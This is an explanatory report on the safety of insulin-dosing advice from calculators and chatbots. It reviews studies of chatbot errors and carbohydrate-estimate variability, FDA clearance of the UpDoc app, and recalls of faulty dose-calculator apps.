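Sometimes the user knows that the advice is wrong for the occasion. The McGill app let people record why they had overridden a suggested bolus, and most of the reasons it listed were factors the calculator did not use (exercise, illness, stress, the menstrual cycle and alcohol). A woman who cuts her dinner dose because she is about to cycle home is correcting the advice. The fix is to collect the missing information or leave the decision to her.

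Sometimes the problem is the interface or the equipment. A patient who can't tell which boxes to fill in on PANDIT gets no advice. Staff on the InControl trial heard complaints about lost connections and too many alarms. PEPPER's participants had to carry a second handset and wear a sensor and an activity monitor, and this complexity was one of the main reasons people withdrew early.

The interface can also increase acceptance. In ABC4D, users who decline a dose have to type in the one they took, so accepting is quicker. At McGill, users only had to acknowledge the weekly notification for the new settings to go into the calculator, and most people leave defaults unchanged. Users also don't always inject the doses they accept. The McGill team relied on what users recorded in the app, and one user described entering imaginary snacks of 15 or 20 g when their blood sugar was low, to see how much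 they could eat before the app suggested a unit of insulin.

The remaining cause is trust, which the McGill list covers with the option "dose is higher than usual". An ordinary calculator gives the same answer to the same entries, and after a few weeks users know roughly what to expect. An adaptive one may suggest 6 units for a meal in March and 7 in April, and someone who has woken up with a severe low will want a reason before taking the extra unit. ABC4D changed its settings without a clinician's approval. Unsworth (2023), in *Clinical evaluation of an adaptive decision support system for insulin dose adjustment*, reports that treatment satisfaction rose less with ABC4D than with the plain calculator, and calls for research into the barriers to trust. At McGill, 10 of the 12 algorithm users interviewed reported strong trust, and half liked the small size of the weekly changes. But the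 interviewees had volunteered, and the two people who analysed the interviews appear, from their initials, to have been on the research team.

A plain percentage can't separate these causes, and it counts a dose cut by half a unit the same as a skipped dose. *A novel method for measuring patients' adherence to insulin dosing guidelines* (Toussi, Choleau and colleagues, 2008) presents five indicators that compare injected doses with recommended ones, using logbooks from a summer camp for people with type 1 diabetes. These indicators measure how far people departed from the advice, but not whether they were right to.

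Glucose readings after the meal can help show whether a rejected dose was right. When PEPPER's users rejected a dose, they typically changed it by 1.5 units, more often down than up. Suppose someone with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit takes 5 units where the program suggested 6.5. If their glucose settles at 195 mg/dL, the full dose would have brought it to about 120, so the program was right. If it settles at 110, the full dose would have brought it to about 35, and rejecting it may have prevented a seizure. PEPPER, ABC4D and the McGill app all collected glucose readings and the doses people said they took, so researchers could do this calculation for thousands of rejected doses.

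## How safe is diabetes advice from chatbots?

A bolus calculator uses the same few numbers every time and puts them through a fixed formula. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude works from whatever the user types. A parent may give a child's glucose but forget to mention the insulin the child took an hour ago, and the chatbot will usually answer anyway. The large language model behind the chatbot learned patterns from text, so it has no written dosing rule for testers to inspect. It also generates text partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice the next time.

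The model can also change after someone has tested it. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in their critical review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, point out that companies update their models without repeating any clinical evaluation, so a score for one version doesn't apply to the next. They add that exam questions appear on web pages that models learn from, so a high exam score may partly reflect memory. Scores also become outdated quickly. Fan, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Poor Performance of Large Language Models*, gave seven chatbots 83 sample questions from the British specialist exam in diabetes and endocrinology in autumn 2024, and only one reached the pass mark of 65%. Models have improved greatly since then, and the more useful tests now look at the advice they give a particular patient.

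### A child with high glucose

Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Boston Children's Hospital tested how language models answer a question that parents of children with type 1 diabetes often face. For *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, they wrote 120 prompts in which a caregiver gives a child's current glucose and asks what to do right now. The prompts combined six glucose values between 250 and 400 mg/dL with 20 descriptions of the child, aged 2 to 17. Adding each of four phrases about recent insulin, recent meals or the type of treatment brought the total to 600. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 600 through the programming interface, and the chat versions of Claude and ChatGPT answered 50 of the original 120.

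An answer failed if it advised a correction dose now without clearly warning the user to account for insulin still active from earlier doses. Advice about spacing out later doses did not count as an adequate warning. The rule is strict, but even a little forgotten insulin can matter in a child. If a child's glucose falls 100 mg/dL per unit and a correction dose aims for 120 mg/dL, half a unit still active would bring the child to 70 mg/dL once the last meal is absorbed, and a whole unit to 20 mg/dL.

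| Answers from | Information in the prompt | Failures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, programmers' interface | Glucose and description only | 34.2% (25.8 to 42.5) |
| Claude, chat interface | Glucose and description only | 58% (44 to 72) |
| ChatGPT, chat interface | Glucose and description only | 98% (94 to 100) |
| All four models, programmers' interface | Child injects basal and mealtime insulin | 38.3% or less for each model |
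| All four models, programmers' interface | A recent insulin dose or meal | Very rare |

Opus 5.5 had the lowest failure rate of the six models on the baseline prompts. As the last row shows, the models seldom advised an immediate correction when told of a recent dose or meal. Their failures therefore came mostly from answering without asking when the child last had insulin. Healey and colleagues recommend that any system for patients check this before it advises a correction.

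A failure rate of 98% doesn't mean that 98% of children would be harmed. A child whose last dose was six hours ago may have no insulin left from it and need the correction. If the child uses a pump, the pump's calculator will normally subtract insulin on board when the parent enters the glucose. Many families have a care plan that says how often they may correct. Healey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how parents would combine such a plan with the chatbot's advice. They also acknowledge that real parents may word their questions differently or upload the child's records.

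The measure also doesn't count failures to recommend insulin. A chatbot that never recommended it would get a perfect score of zero, even though a child at 400 mg/dL with rising ketones may need insulin urgently. Healey and colleagues identify failure to recognize ketoacidosis as a separate danger that needs its own test.

Chance would not easily explain the difference between the two Claude results. The chat product may have run a different model, and companies usually add their own instructions to chat products. Testing through the programming interface (API) is cheaper, but the results may not match what a parent sees on a phone.

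### A language model as the judge

The Boston study produced 2,500 answers, too many for a few specialists to read, so Healey and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.5, grade them. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer recommended immediate insulin, whether it warned against stacking doses, and whether that warning concerned insulin that might still be active from an earlier dose. These three judgements determined whether the answer failed. This method is more flexible than Farahani and colleagues' checker, which looked for fixed labels, because a language model can recognise a warning in any wording.

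One person then marked 200 of the answers, including all 100 from the chat interfaces. Cohen's kappa between that person and GPT-5.5 was 0.86 for the insulin advice, 0.87 for whether there was a warning, 0.74 for whether the warning was adequate and 0.94 for the final verdict. If about half the answers were failures, a kappa of 0.94 means they agreed on 97% of verdicts. They agreed least on adequacy, but it changes the verdict only when an answer both recommends insulin and contains some warning, which is probably why they agreed more on the verdict.

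That is good evidence that the overall rates are about right, but weaker evidence for comparisons between models. The 100 answers that the person checked from the programmers' interface covered four models and five kinds of prompt, or about five answers per combination, so the check could easily have missed a judge that was too lenient towards one model. The judge, GPT-5.5, was made by OpenAI, which also made some of the models tested, but favouritism seems unlikely because ChatGPT got the worst result and the person checked all its answers. Since only one person marked the answers, we can't tell from the study how often two people would have disagreed.

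### When clinicians prefer the model's answers

In other studies, the models appear to outperform doctors. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.1 that explains glucose-monitor data to patients. The researchers made 12 cases by pairing real sensor records with invented patient histories, with 12 questions for each case. Six senior British diabetes clinicians each answered the questions for two cases, and the system answered all 144. Three clinicians then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing its source or rating their own.

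| Average rating | System | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 |
| Guideline adherence | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Usefulness for taking action | 4.42 | 3.43 |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 |
| All six qualities | 4.37 | 3.58 |

Raters raised major safety concerns in only three of 432 ratings for each source. Three people rated each answer, so these concerns apply to between one and three of the 144 answers from each source.

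The blinding mostly failed, as raters correctly identified the source in 80.7% of ratings. The difference in length probably helped them, since the system's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73. Most raters gave higher scores to answers they believed came from the system, though those answers may have been better. The clinicians also wrote without the templates and reference material that the system had. With more time and guidance on style, they might have written longer, warmer answers.

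The accuracy score, which matters most for safety, is the least reliable of the six. Guo and colleagues measured agreement between raters with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. For accuracy it was 0.087 for a single rater and 0.223 for the average of three. These values are low partly because most answers scored 4 or 5, which left little variation between answers. Even so, a single clinician's accuracy rating is a very poor guide to which answer was more accurate.

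As a sensible precaution, Guo and colleagues had also instructed the system not to recommend starting a drug or changing a dose, so the safety result does not cover advice on insulin doses. Raters left 23 written comments with their safety flags, 20 of them about the system's answers. In 13 of those 20, raters said the system had misjudged who qualifies for a GLP-1 drug under the National Health Service's weight rules, which suggests one place where problems might begin.

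Lay readers had shown a similar preference earlier. In Lundervold (2025), they rated answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, above those from health professionals in 46.7% of evaluations and below them in 23.3%. The ratings measured how knowledgeable, helpful and kind an answer seemed to readers, who usually had no way to check it.

He, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, let their models name drugs and doses. They took three small models that anyone can download and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on outpatient records from a hospital in Chengdu to reproduce its doctors' orders. Five endocrinologists rated 300 recommendations without knowing which model had written them. With fine-tuning, the best model's score for medication accuracy rose from 2.96 to 4.48 out of 5, and its safety score from 3.60 to 4.66. Of the 300 recommendations,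 32 (10.7%) were considered potentially risky by at least one endocrinologist, for example because they increased treatment without good reason.

The 10.7% is hard to interpret. The paper is unclear about whether the 300 included answers from before the fine-tuning, which scored much worse. If the five raters had flagged recommendations independently, each would have needed to flag only about 2% to reach 10.7%. The set also included no real doctors' orders for comparison, and doctors' advice can worry other doctors too. In the British study, clinicians' answers drew a minor or major safety flag in 10.4% of ratings.

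One published example is more worrying than the percentage. The input describes a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and high blood lipids at a follow-up visit, but gives no glucose reading, weight or earlier dose. The fine-tuned model recommended 11 units of a long-acting insulin, exactly the dose his doctor had prescribed, though nothing in the input could determine that number. Either the example leaves out part of what the model received, or the model was trained on this man's record and the match reflects memorization rather than judgement. The model also left out the cholesterol drug his doctor had ordered.

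### The same photograph, five hundred times

Most studies put each question to a chatbot once. For instance, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, asked 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease once each.

Tim Street, an independent researcher who develops open-source insulin-pump software, has measured how much chatbots' answers vary when the same question is repeated. For Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* (April 2026), he sent each of 13 meal photographs to each of four models more than 500 times and asked for the carbohydrate content, using the same prompt and the lowest randomness the models allowed. The table gives each model's typical variation (the standard deviation as a share of the average) and the largest gap between two answers for the same photograph, converted to insulin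 at 1 unit per 10 g. The last column is for a cheese sandwich whose bread contained 40 g of carbohydrate according to the packet.

| Model | Typical variation | Largest gap, in units of insulin | Average estimate for the 40 g sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 13.6 | 28 g |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 16.6 | 74 g |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 16.2 | 28 g |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 42.9 | 28 g |

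Estimates varied most for a plate of paella, which Gemini 2.5 Pro put at anywhere from 55 to 484 g of carbohydrate. A maximum-dose setting would block the 48-unit bolus implied by the highest estimate, but not the doses for the sandwich, which look ordinary. For the person in the earlier examples, whose glucose falls 50 mg/dL per unit, an estimate of 74 g for the sandwich would mean 3.4 units too many and a glucose 170 mg/dL lower than intended. Claude estimated about 28 g for the sandwich in all 510 attempts, which would leave the same person's glucose about 60 mg/dL too high each time.

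Asking the same question repeatedly can therefore show that a model's answers vary, but not that a consistent answer is wrong. The confidence scores that the models returned with their estimates had almost no relation to accuracy. On the five photographs with the most reliable carbohydrate values, 37% of GPT-5.4's answers would have made the insulin dose wrong by more than 2 units. The sandwich was probably one of the five, so it may account for about half of those errors, and the percentage could be very different for another five meals.

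People don't photograph a meal from exactly the same angle twice, which adds another source of variation. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, photographed 20 meals in two ways each, changing the camera angle or the arrangement of dishes, and ran each picture 60 times through GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. They split the variation with a simple identity. The average squared difference between an estimate from photograph A and one from photograph B equals

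(average for A − average for B)² + variance for A + variance for B

Suppose carbohydrate estimates for a meal average 60 g when it is photographed from above and 72 g from the side, each with a standard deviation of 5 g. The expected squared difference between one estimate from each photograph is 144 + 25 + 25 = 194, so the two typically differ by about 14 g. Averaging many estimates from each photograph removes the two 25s but leaves the 12 g gap between the photographs, which only more photographs can reduce.

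GPT-5.1's estimates varied more than those of the older GPT-4o, mainly because they changed more when the photograph changed. Wang and colleagues measured consistency but did not compare any estimate with the true value. Two of the three researchers hold shares in a company that wants to sell this technology.

Some accuracy studies look much more favourable. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, compared the four chatbots' estimates with clinicians' calculations for 124 meals. ChatGPT matched the clinicians within a margin of 5%, and the others tended to underestimate by amounts the team considered acceptable. In *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, the chatbot's estimates for 150 food items averaged 38.0 g, compared with 35.2 g for the dietitians' estimates.

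A chatbot's carbohydrate estimates can be right on average and still lead to wrong insulin doses. If it estimates a 60 g lunch at 40 g half the time and 80 g the other half, the average is correct, but every dose would be 2 units wrong, and someone aiming for 120 mg/dL would end up at 220 or 20. The same brand can also rank differently in the two kinds of study. Claude was the most consistent in Street's test, but Zagaroli and colleagues found that its errors had the widest spread across meals. Both can be true, because a model may give the same answer for each photograph every time and still be far too low for some meals and about right for others.

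The newest models still show this pattern, at least for energy. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026) compared estimates from meal photographs with measured intake in a feeding trial. In one condition, Gemini 4 Argon underestimated a day's energy by 0.5% on average, but the range expected to contain 95% of days ran from 31% too low to 30% too high. Fewer than half of the daily estimates were within 800 kJ (about 190 kcal) of measured intake. Errors in carbohydrate estimates may be larger or smaller.

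### The same pump record, fifty times

Unlike a wrong carbohydrate estimate, which affects one meal, a wrong pump setting affects every dose until someone changes it. In Diabettech's *Five AI models, three users, one finding* (April 2026), Street gave five models a week of glucose and pump data from three people and asked for new settings, 1,950 times in total. The three people needed very different amounts of insulin, but in 90% of cases a model's recommendation was closer to its average for all three than to the person's actual setting. Two of the models gave almost the same numbers when asked for typical pump settings without any data.

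The recommendations came much closer to the three people's own settings once Street included those settings in the prompt. This is weak evidence of better advice on the carbohydrate ratio, because two of the three people did not log meals. Their records held no data from which to calculate the ratio, and the models mostly repeated the number in the prompt. The settings are also a weak standard for judging the recommendations, since the three people had chosen them themselves and different settings might have suited them better.

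By August an Android app was selling a more structured version of the same idea. It packaged a user's pump data into a file, supplied fixed prompts for the chatbot of the user's choice, and checked the answer. In Diabettech's *The world's first digital endo*, Street ran that process on his own 14-day record with eleven models, up to 50 times each. The models copied figures from the record more accurately than in April, when none had quoted more than two-thirds of its glucose readings correctly. In August, at least 96.8% of the figures they quoted were in the file.

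Their conclusions still varied. Gemini 3.6 Flash lowered the limit on total insulin on board in 49 of 50 conversations, but it proposed 18 different combinations of that limit and the maximum basal rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the correction factor from 56 mg/dL per unit in 20 of 48 conversations, to values from 30 to 180. If 56 is right, and glucose is 220 mg/dL with a target of 120, a factor of 30 gives a dose of 3.3 units, which would lower glucose to about 33 mg/dL, while a factor of 180 gives 0.6 units, which would leave it near 190.

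The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two others left the safety limits unchanged in every conversation. The app's file omitted basal insulin, so it gave a daily total of 20 units instead of about 36. Claude Opus 5 corrected for this in every answer the app accepted, while Gemini 3.6 Flash used the 20-unit total in 49 of 50 conversations. The app checked only the format of each answer, so it would accept a correction factor of 180 as readily as one of 56. According to Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop*, the developer withdrew the app after Street published the results.

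These results all come from one man's glucose record, which shows good control, with 86% of time in range. Street also wrote the *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models* (January 2026), in which a British diabetes technology network warned that general chatbots cannot safely recommend insulin doses, so his tests support a position he had already taken. He has put the data and code from the August test online, so other researchers can easily check it, and they should do so with more people's records.

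### Why the studies seem to disagree

The favourable studies mostly score explanations or compare averages, while the alarming ones follow individual answers through to an insulin dose. A model can do well in the first kind of study and badly in the second. For example, GPT-5.1 could explain a week of sensor data more clearly than a hurried consultant but also recommend a correction dose without asking about the last injection.

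The studies also differ in whether they compared the chatbot with people. Guo and colleagues compared the model with clinicians but did not test it on doses. Healey and colleagues tested doses, as did Street, but neither study had parents, nurses or patients answer the same questions. People also misjudge carbohydrate, and a tired parent may forget to account for insulin still active from an earlier dose. These studies show that the advice can be dangerous, but they can't show whether families who use it make more mistakes than families who don't.

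The safety of chatbot advice depends on what users type and what they do with the reply. NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the largest study of the public using language models for medical decisions found risks for people seeking advice. That study was not specific to diabetes. Kishore and Navaneethan found no randomised trial of a language model in a diabetes care workflow in literature up to December 2025. Their search was selective and neither is a clinician, so they may have missed something, but a completed trial of chatbot insulin advice would be hard to overlook. A search of a trial registry in August 2026 found one relevant trial, of a tool covering high blood pressure, diabetes and blood lipids, which had not begun recruiting.

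One suggestion is for developers to let the language model handle the conversation and pass the numbers to an ordinary calculator with fixed dose limits. The Stanford voice assistant, since developed into a cleared product, similarly used written rules to set doses. This would remove random variation from the arithmetic, and the calculator could be set to require the time and size of the last dose. It would not correct a wrong number from the model, however. If the model supplied 74 g of carbohydrate for the cheese sandwich, the calculator would still recommend 7.4 units of insulin when 4 would be enough.

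## What must a system prove before it is sold, and what faults appeared later?

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin app for type 2 diabetes that pairs a chatbot with a fixed dosing rule. The app grew out of the Stanford voice-assistant trial. The FDA did not ask for a clinical study, because the company only had to show that UpDoc was equivalent to an older device.

### Equivalent to an earlier device

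In the United States, any type of medical device that was not on the market by May 1976 starts in class III, the highest-risk class, and needs full premarket approval. FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) describes two easier routes. In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a similar device already legally on sale, called a predicate. If no suitable predicate exists, the company can make a De Novo request. FDA then creates a new class with its own conditions, and later products can use the first one as their predicate.

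In June 2018, FDA created a class for DreaMed's Advisor Pro through the De Novo route. The class covers software that uses data such as continuous glucose monitor readings to recommend changes to insulin treatment. Companies must supply "robust data" showing that the recommendations are clinically valid and that users understand them. The standard is less demanding than it sounds, since Advisor Pro's own evidence included the comparison with nine doctors on 15 patients.

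### Advice that FDA does not review

Some decision-support software is not legally a device at all, so its makers need no clearance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, sets out four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments;
- it works from ordinary medical information, such as test results and guidelines;
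- it advises a health professional, not a patient;
- the professional can check the basis of the advice and need not rely mainly on it.

Under the first condition, a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern. The table applies the conditions to diabetes software. Its third and last rows are inferences, and the others are the FDA's own examples.

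| Software | Device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds a doctor that an HbA1c test is due | No | Meets all four conditions |
| Lists next steps for a patient with prediabetes | No | Meets all four conditions |
| Lists type 2 drugs for a doctor, with reasons | Probably not | Appears to meet all four |
| Calculates a bolus for a patient | Yes | Advises a patient, and the decision is urgent |
| Warns a doctor of possible lows from monitor data | Yes | Analyses a pattern, and the decision is urgent |
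| Recommends pump settings from monitor data | Yes | Analyses a pattern |

The Taiwanese drug adviser that ruled out SGLT2 inhibitors for nine of ten invented patients is software of the third kind. A company could probably sell it to American hospitals without FDA review, on the theory that a doctor would notice the mistake. FDA's guidance discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and this is one reason the agency treats software that gives urgent advice as a device. But doctors can also approve advice too readily when there is no hurry, as may have happened in the Shanghai trial.

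FDA loosened the rules in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA will no longer enforce device requirements just because a program gives one recommendation instead of a list, provided only one is clinically appropriate. This change should rarely exempt insulin-dosing software, because specialists given the same records often choose different doses.

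European regulators also treated dose calculators as medical devices, at least in 2015, when Huckvale and colleagues judged that the apps "almost certainly" met the legal definition in both Europe and the United States.

### What UpDoc had to show

FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc 85 days after receiving the application. The app is prescription-only, for adults with type 2 diabetes, and its instructions rule out use in type 1. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, doses, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. The software works out the next dose from the clinician's plan.

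The predicate was d-Nav, the handheld dosing device that did well in a six-month trial. In its decision summary, FDA wrote "Not applicable" under clinical studies. It relied instead on software documentation, cybersecurity testing and human-factors studies, in which patients and clinicians attempted the critical tasks. FDA concluded that they could complete the tasks without errors that would endanger patients, but the public summary does not give the number of participants or describe the tasks.

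| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Keypad or linked meter | Keypad, voice, chat or linked device |
| How often the dose can rise | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, set by the clinician |
| Largest single change | 20% (30% for some increases) | 20% by default, but the clinician can change it |
| Symptoms | Not collected | Can change the dose or lock the app |

These differences could matter. If someone starts on 20 units and both programs raise the dose by 20% as often as they can, after four weeks d-Nav will have made four increases and reached 41 units, while UpDoc on a three-day schedule will have made nine and reached 103. In practice, falling glucose or the clinician's maximum dose would normally stop the increases long before that. Still, two "equivalent" devices can have quite different limits, and d-Nav's trial provides little evidence about a faster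 plan that a clinician sets up in UpDoc.

The Stanford trial does not fill the gap. Only 16 people used its voice assistant, and Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that the trial ended three months before UpDoc was founded.

UpDoc can take readings from a continuous glucose monitor and recommends insulin changes, which sounds much like the stricter class FDA created for Advisor Pro. FDA instead reviewed it as a drug-dose calculator, like d-Nav. The regulation for drug-dose calculators was written for lung-function calculators and has no detailed list of special controls, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications. According to its summaries, two calculators that use monitor readings, in the Omnipod 5 pump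 system and the BlueStar app, went through clinical studies before clearance. The Omnipod study measured glucose in the four hours after a bolus.

### Permission to change

A company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety. UpDoc also won approval for a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes it can make without asking again. FDA's decision summary announces six categories but lists only five, which is also the number in the company's own summary:

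- default settings and definitions, including the usual glucose target, the maximum dose a clinician can set and the symptoms that count as hypoglycaemia;
- new insulins and their dose ranges;
- new dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting and corrections before meals;
- the interface, including more languages;
- new ways of entering data, such as voice commands or another glucose monitor.

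After any change, the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same entries always give the same dose. The software must pass all its automated tests, including old ones that check whether an update has broken something. Glucose readings sent from another device must match typed ones exactly, with no unit conversion errors. Specialists also review the changes.

A 100% pass mark is right for arithmetic, because a calculator that gets one dose in a thousand wrong has a fault that needs fixing. But passing every test is less reassuring if the tests aren't thorough. A company could run 10,000 tests without trying a phone set to a different country, and two of the recalled apps described below failed on such phones.

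The third category is the broadest. Carbohydrate counting would introduce the entry that people most often get wrong, and corrections before meals can add to insulin still active from earlier doses. But d-Nav already offers carbohydrate counting, and UpDoc's company says the new features stay within the cleared dosing logic. Treating a new language as an interface change is reasonable for buttons and written instructions. If the company also used the new language in spoken conversation, testers would need to check again whether the software understands what patients say.

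### Is the conversation safe enough?

Neither FDA document mentions a language model. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, the company announced the clearance in June 2026 and described UpDoc as the first medical software of its kind to use patient-facing language models. Innolitics was not sure at the time whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. Two law firms, McGuireWoods and Steptoe, take it to mean the December clearance.

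The argument for clearing UpDoc without a trial is that the model doesn't choose the dose. Steptoe describes the dosing logic as "locked-down" and the model as tightly constrained. A clinician has approved the plan, testers can check the dosing rule on any number of cases, and a mistake in the conversation cannot push the dose past the clinician's maximum. If a patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

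The rule can fail when the model records a patient's information incorrectly. Suppose a patient takes 30 units of basal insulin, and the plan lowers the dose after any morning reading below 70 mg/dL and raises it if the three-day average is above 130. The patient reports 150, 140 and 65, so the dose should fall. If the software records the last reading as 165, the average becomes 152 and the dose could rise to 36 units. The calculation is correct and the change is within the 20% limit, but the patient has just had a low reading and should take less. The lock can also fail if a patient mentions feeling shaky overnight and the model doesn't record it as a symptom.

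Testers could measure this by acting out conversations with known facts, including corrections, accents and background noise, and comparing the software's records with the script. They would need many conversations, because even after 300 without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, by the same rule of three that applies to severe lows. With 1,000 patients checking in daily, that would mean up to ten wrong records a day. Reading each number back to the patient would catch many of these errors.

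FDA may have seen tests like these, because it says the company tested the software comprehensively in the situations it expected. But Innolitics points out that the public record doesn't identify the model, its version or how the company validated it. The change plan doesn't mention replacing the model, so outsiders can't tell whether a replacement would need a new clearance or whether the company could decide that it doesn't affect safety. The design seems reasonable for a once-a-day dose with a firm maximum, but the company should publish the conversation's error rate. That figure would matter more if later products give the model more of the decision, as Steptoe expects.

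### Forty-six calculators that nobody had checked

Most early dose calculators on phones seem to have had no official review. Huckvale and colleagues searched the British Apple and Android app stores in August 2013 and found 46 insulin-dose calculators, none of which appeared to have completed even the basic registration for a medical device. At least two researchers independently assessed each app. When they could get an app's formula, they checked the app's answers against it over a wide range of entries.

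Of the 21 apps with a known formula, 18 gave the expected answers when every entry was present and sensible. Even so, 31 of all 46 apps (67%) could show a wrong or inappropriate dose through no fault of the user. The table shows how some of these faults would affect the person in the first bolus example (1 unit per 10 g of carbohydrate, 50 mg/dL per unit, target 120 mg/dL).

| Fault | Apps | Example |
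|---|---|---|
| Treats a missing glucose reading as zero | 13 | Glucose is 220 before a 60 g meal: 3.6 units instead of 8, ending at 340 |
| Doesn't reduce the meal dose when glucose is below target | 6 | Glucose is 70 before a 60 g meal: 6 units instead of 5, ending at 70 |
| Can show an old dose after an entry changes | 17 | Meal changed from 60 g to 30 g: 3 units too many |
| Leaves the user to allow for insulin on board | 35 | 1.5 units too many, as when the earlier dose was forgotten in the bolus example |

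At least four of the 35 apps in the last row are not among the 31, so two thirds is arguably a low estimate of how many apps were unsafe to follow. American apps required users to enter the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, while most German apps required the inverse, and half of all the apps had labels that didn't make clear which to enter.

Only one app had no faults. Paid apps were no better than free ones, and Apple's checks before release made no significant difference. Many developers told the researchers that their app was a personal project, often for a relative or friend. By October 2014, people had downloaded the Android versions alone at least 105,000 times. Developers had updated 18 of the 41 apps still on sale but fixed only one of the known faults.

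These results are old, and the apps on sale today may be much better. More recent work has looked at other questions. *Functions of mHealth Diabetes Apps That Enable the Provision of Pharmaceutical Care* reviewed the features of popular apps but not their arithmetic. In the survey *Popular Diabetes Apps and the Impact of Diabetes App Use*, 29 of 120 people with type 1 diabetes who calculated doses with an app said it had given wrong results. Some of those errors were probably the users' own typing mistakes.

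### Faults in cleared products

Cleared calculators have had faults too, but their makers have to report and correct them, so the public can see what went wrong. These corrections count as recalls even when the remedy is a software update. Class I recalls, the most serious, are for faults that could cause serious injury or death, while class II recalls are for faults whose harm, if any, is likely to be temporary or treatable.

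FDA cleared Roche's Accu-Chek Connect app in March 2015 as a drug-dose calculator like UpDoc. The app had its first recall within a month, according to Comstock's *Roche gets FDA clearance, brief recall for diabetes management app*. A later recall began in December 2016 because the app could disregard earlier boluses, according to PlainRecalls' *Accu-Chek Connect Diabetes Management App*. In March 2017 Roche warned of an error in calculating active insulin that could make the recommended dose too high, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall AccuChek Connect Diabetes Management App*. In June Roche told users that changing the phone's region could change the app's units, according to FDA records. All five recalls involved the bolus calculator, according to Muoio's *Roche’s Accu-Chek diabetes management app receives its fifth FDA recall*. FDA issued the fifth in February, about eight months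 after Roche had released an update that fixed the fault.

The Android app for Insulet's Omnipod 5 had a dangerous fault. The pump adjusts basal insulin automatically, but users request boluses through a calculator. If a user typed ".3" instead of "0.3", the app ignored the decimal point and entered 3 units. For a child whose glucose falls 100 mg/dL per unit, the extra 2.7 units would lower it by 270 mg/dL. A sensible maximum dose setting would not block 3 units. Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues Class I recall label* reports that the fault affected up to 27,000 users in the United States, Germany and Britain. Insulet learned of it from users and had received two reports of harm or other adverse events, according to its *Medical Device Correction* (2023).

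An update probably introduced the fault, since the FDA lists versions 1.1 to 1.2.3 as faulty, while Insulet's American handheld controllers ran version 1.0.91 and were unaffected. Automated tests can miss an error like this if they pass the number 0.3 straight to the calculator instead of typing it on the screen. A human-factors study could have caught it, but only if someone entered a dose below 1 unit without the leading zero. If one person in five leaves out the zero and three participants try such a dose, the chance that nobody triggers the fault is about 50%.

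Insulet's iPhone app had two class II recalls in 2025. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) covers the first, in May. People who changed their phone to a region that writes decimals with a comma could not enter a decimal, according to ItsRecalled's *Insulet Corporation recalls Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System*. FDA records show that Insulet began the second in September because typing a digit while using the phone's magnifier could enter it twice. Someone who wanted 5 units could request 55. A maximum-dose setting should catch an error that large, but it might not catch 11 units entered instead of 1, because 11 is an ordinary dose for many people.

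A fault can also do harm without changing any calculation. Reinstalling Medtronic's InPen app for Android could stop its alerts from sounding on a silenced phone, which might delay an insulin dose, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0958-2026*.

| Fault | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Accu-Chek ignored or miscalculated earlier insulin | Checking doses against a correct calculator, with earlier boluses in the record |
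| Accu-Chek units and Omnipod decimals went wrong after a region change | Repeating the tests with different phone settings |
| Omnipod ignored a leading decimal point | Typing each dose in every way a user might |
| Omnipod doubled a digit under the magnifier | Human-factors tests that include people with poor sight |
| InPen lost its alerts | Reinstalling the app and waiting for an alert |

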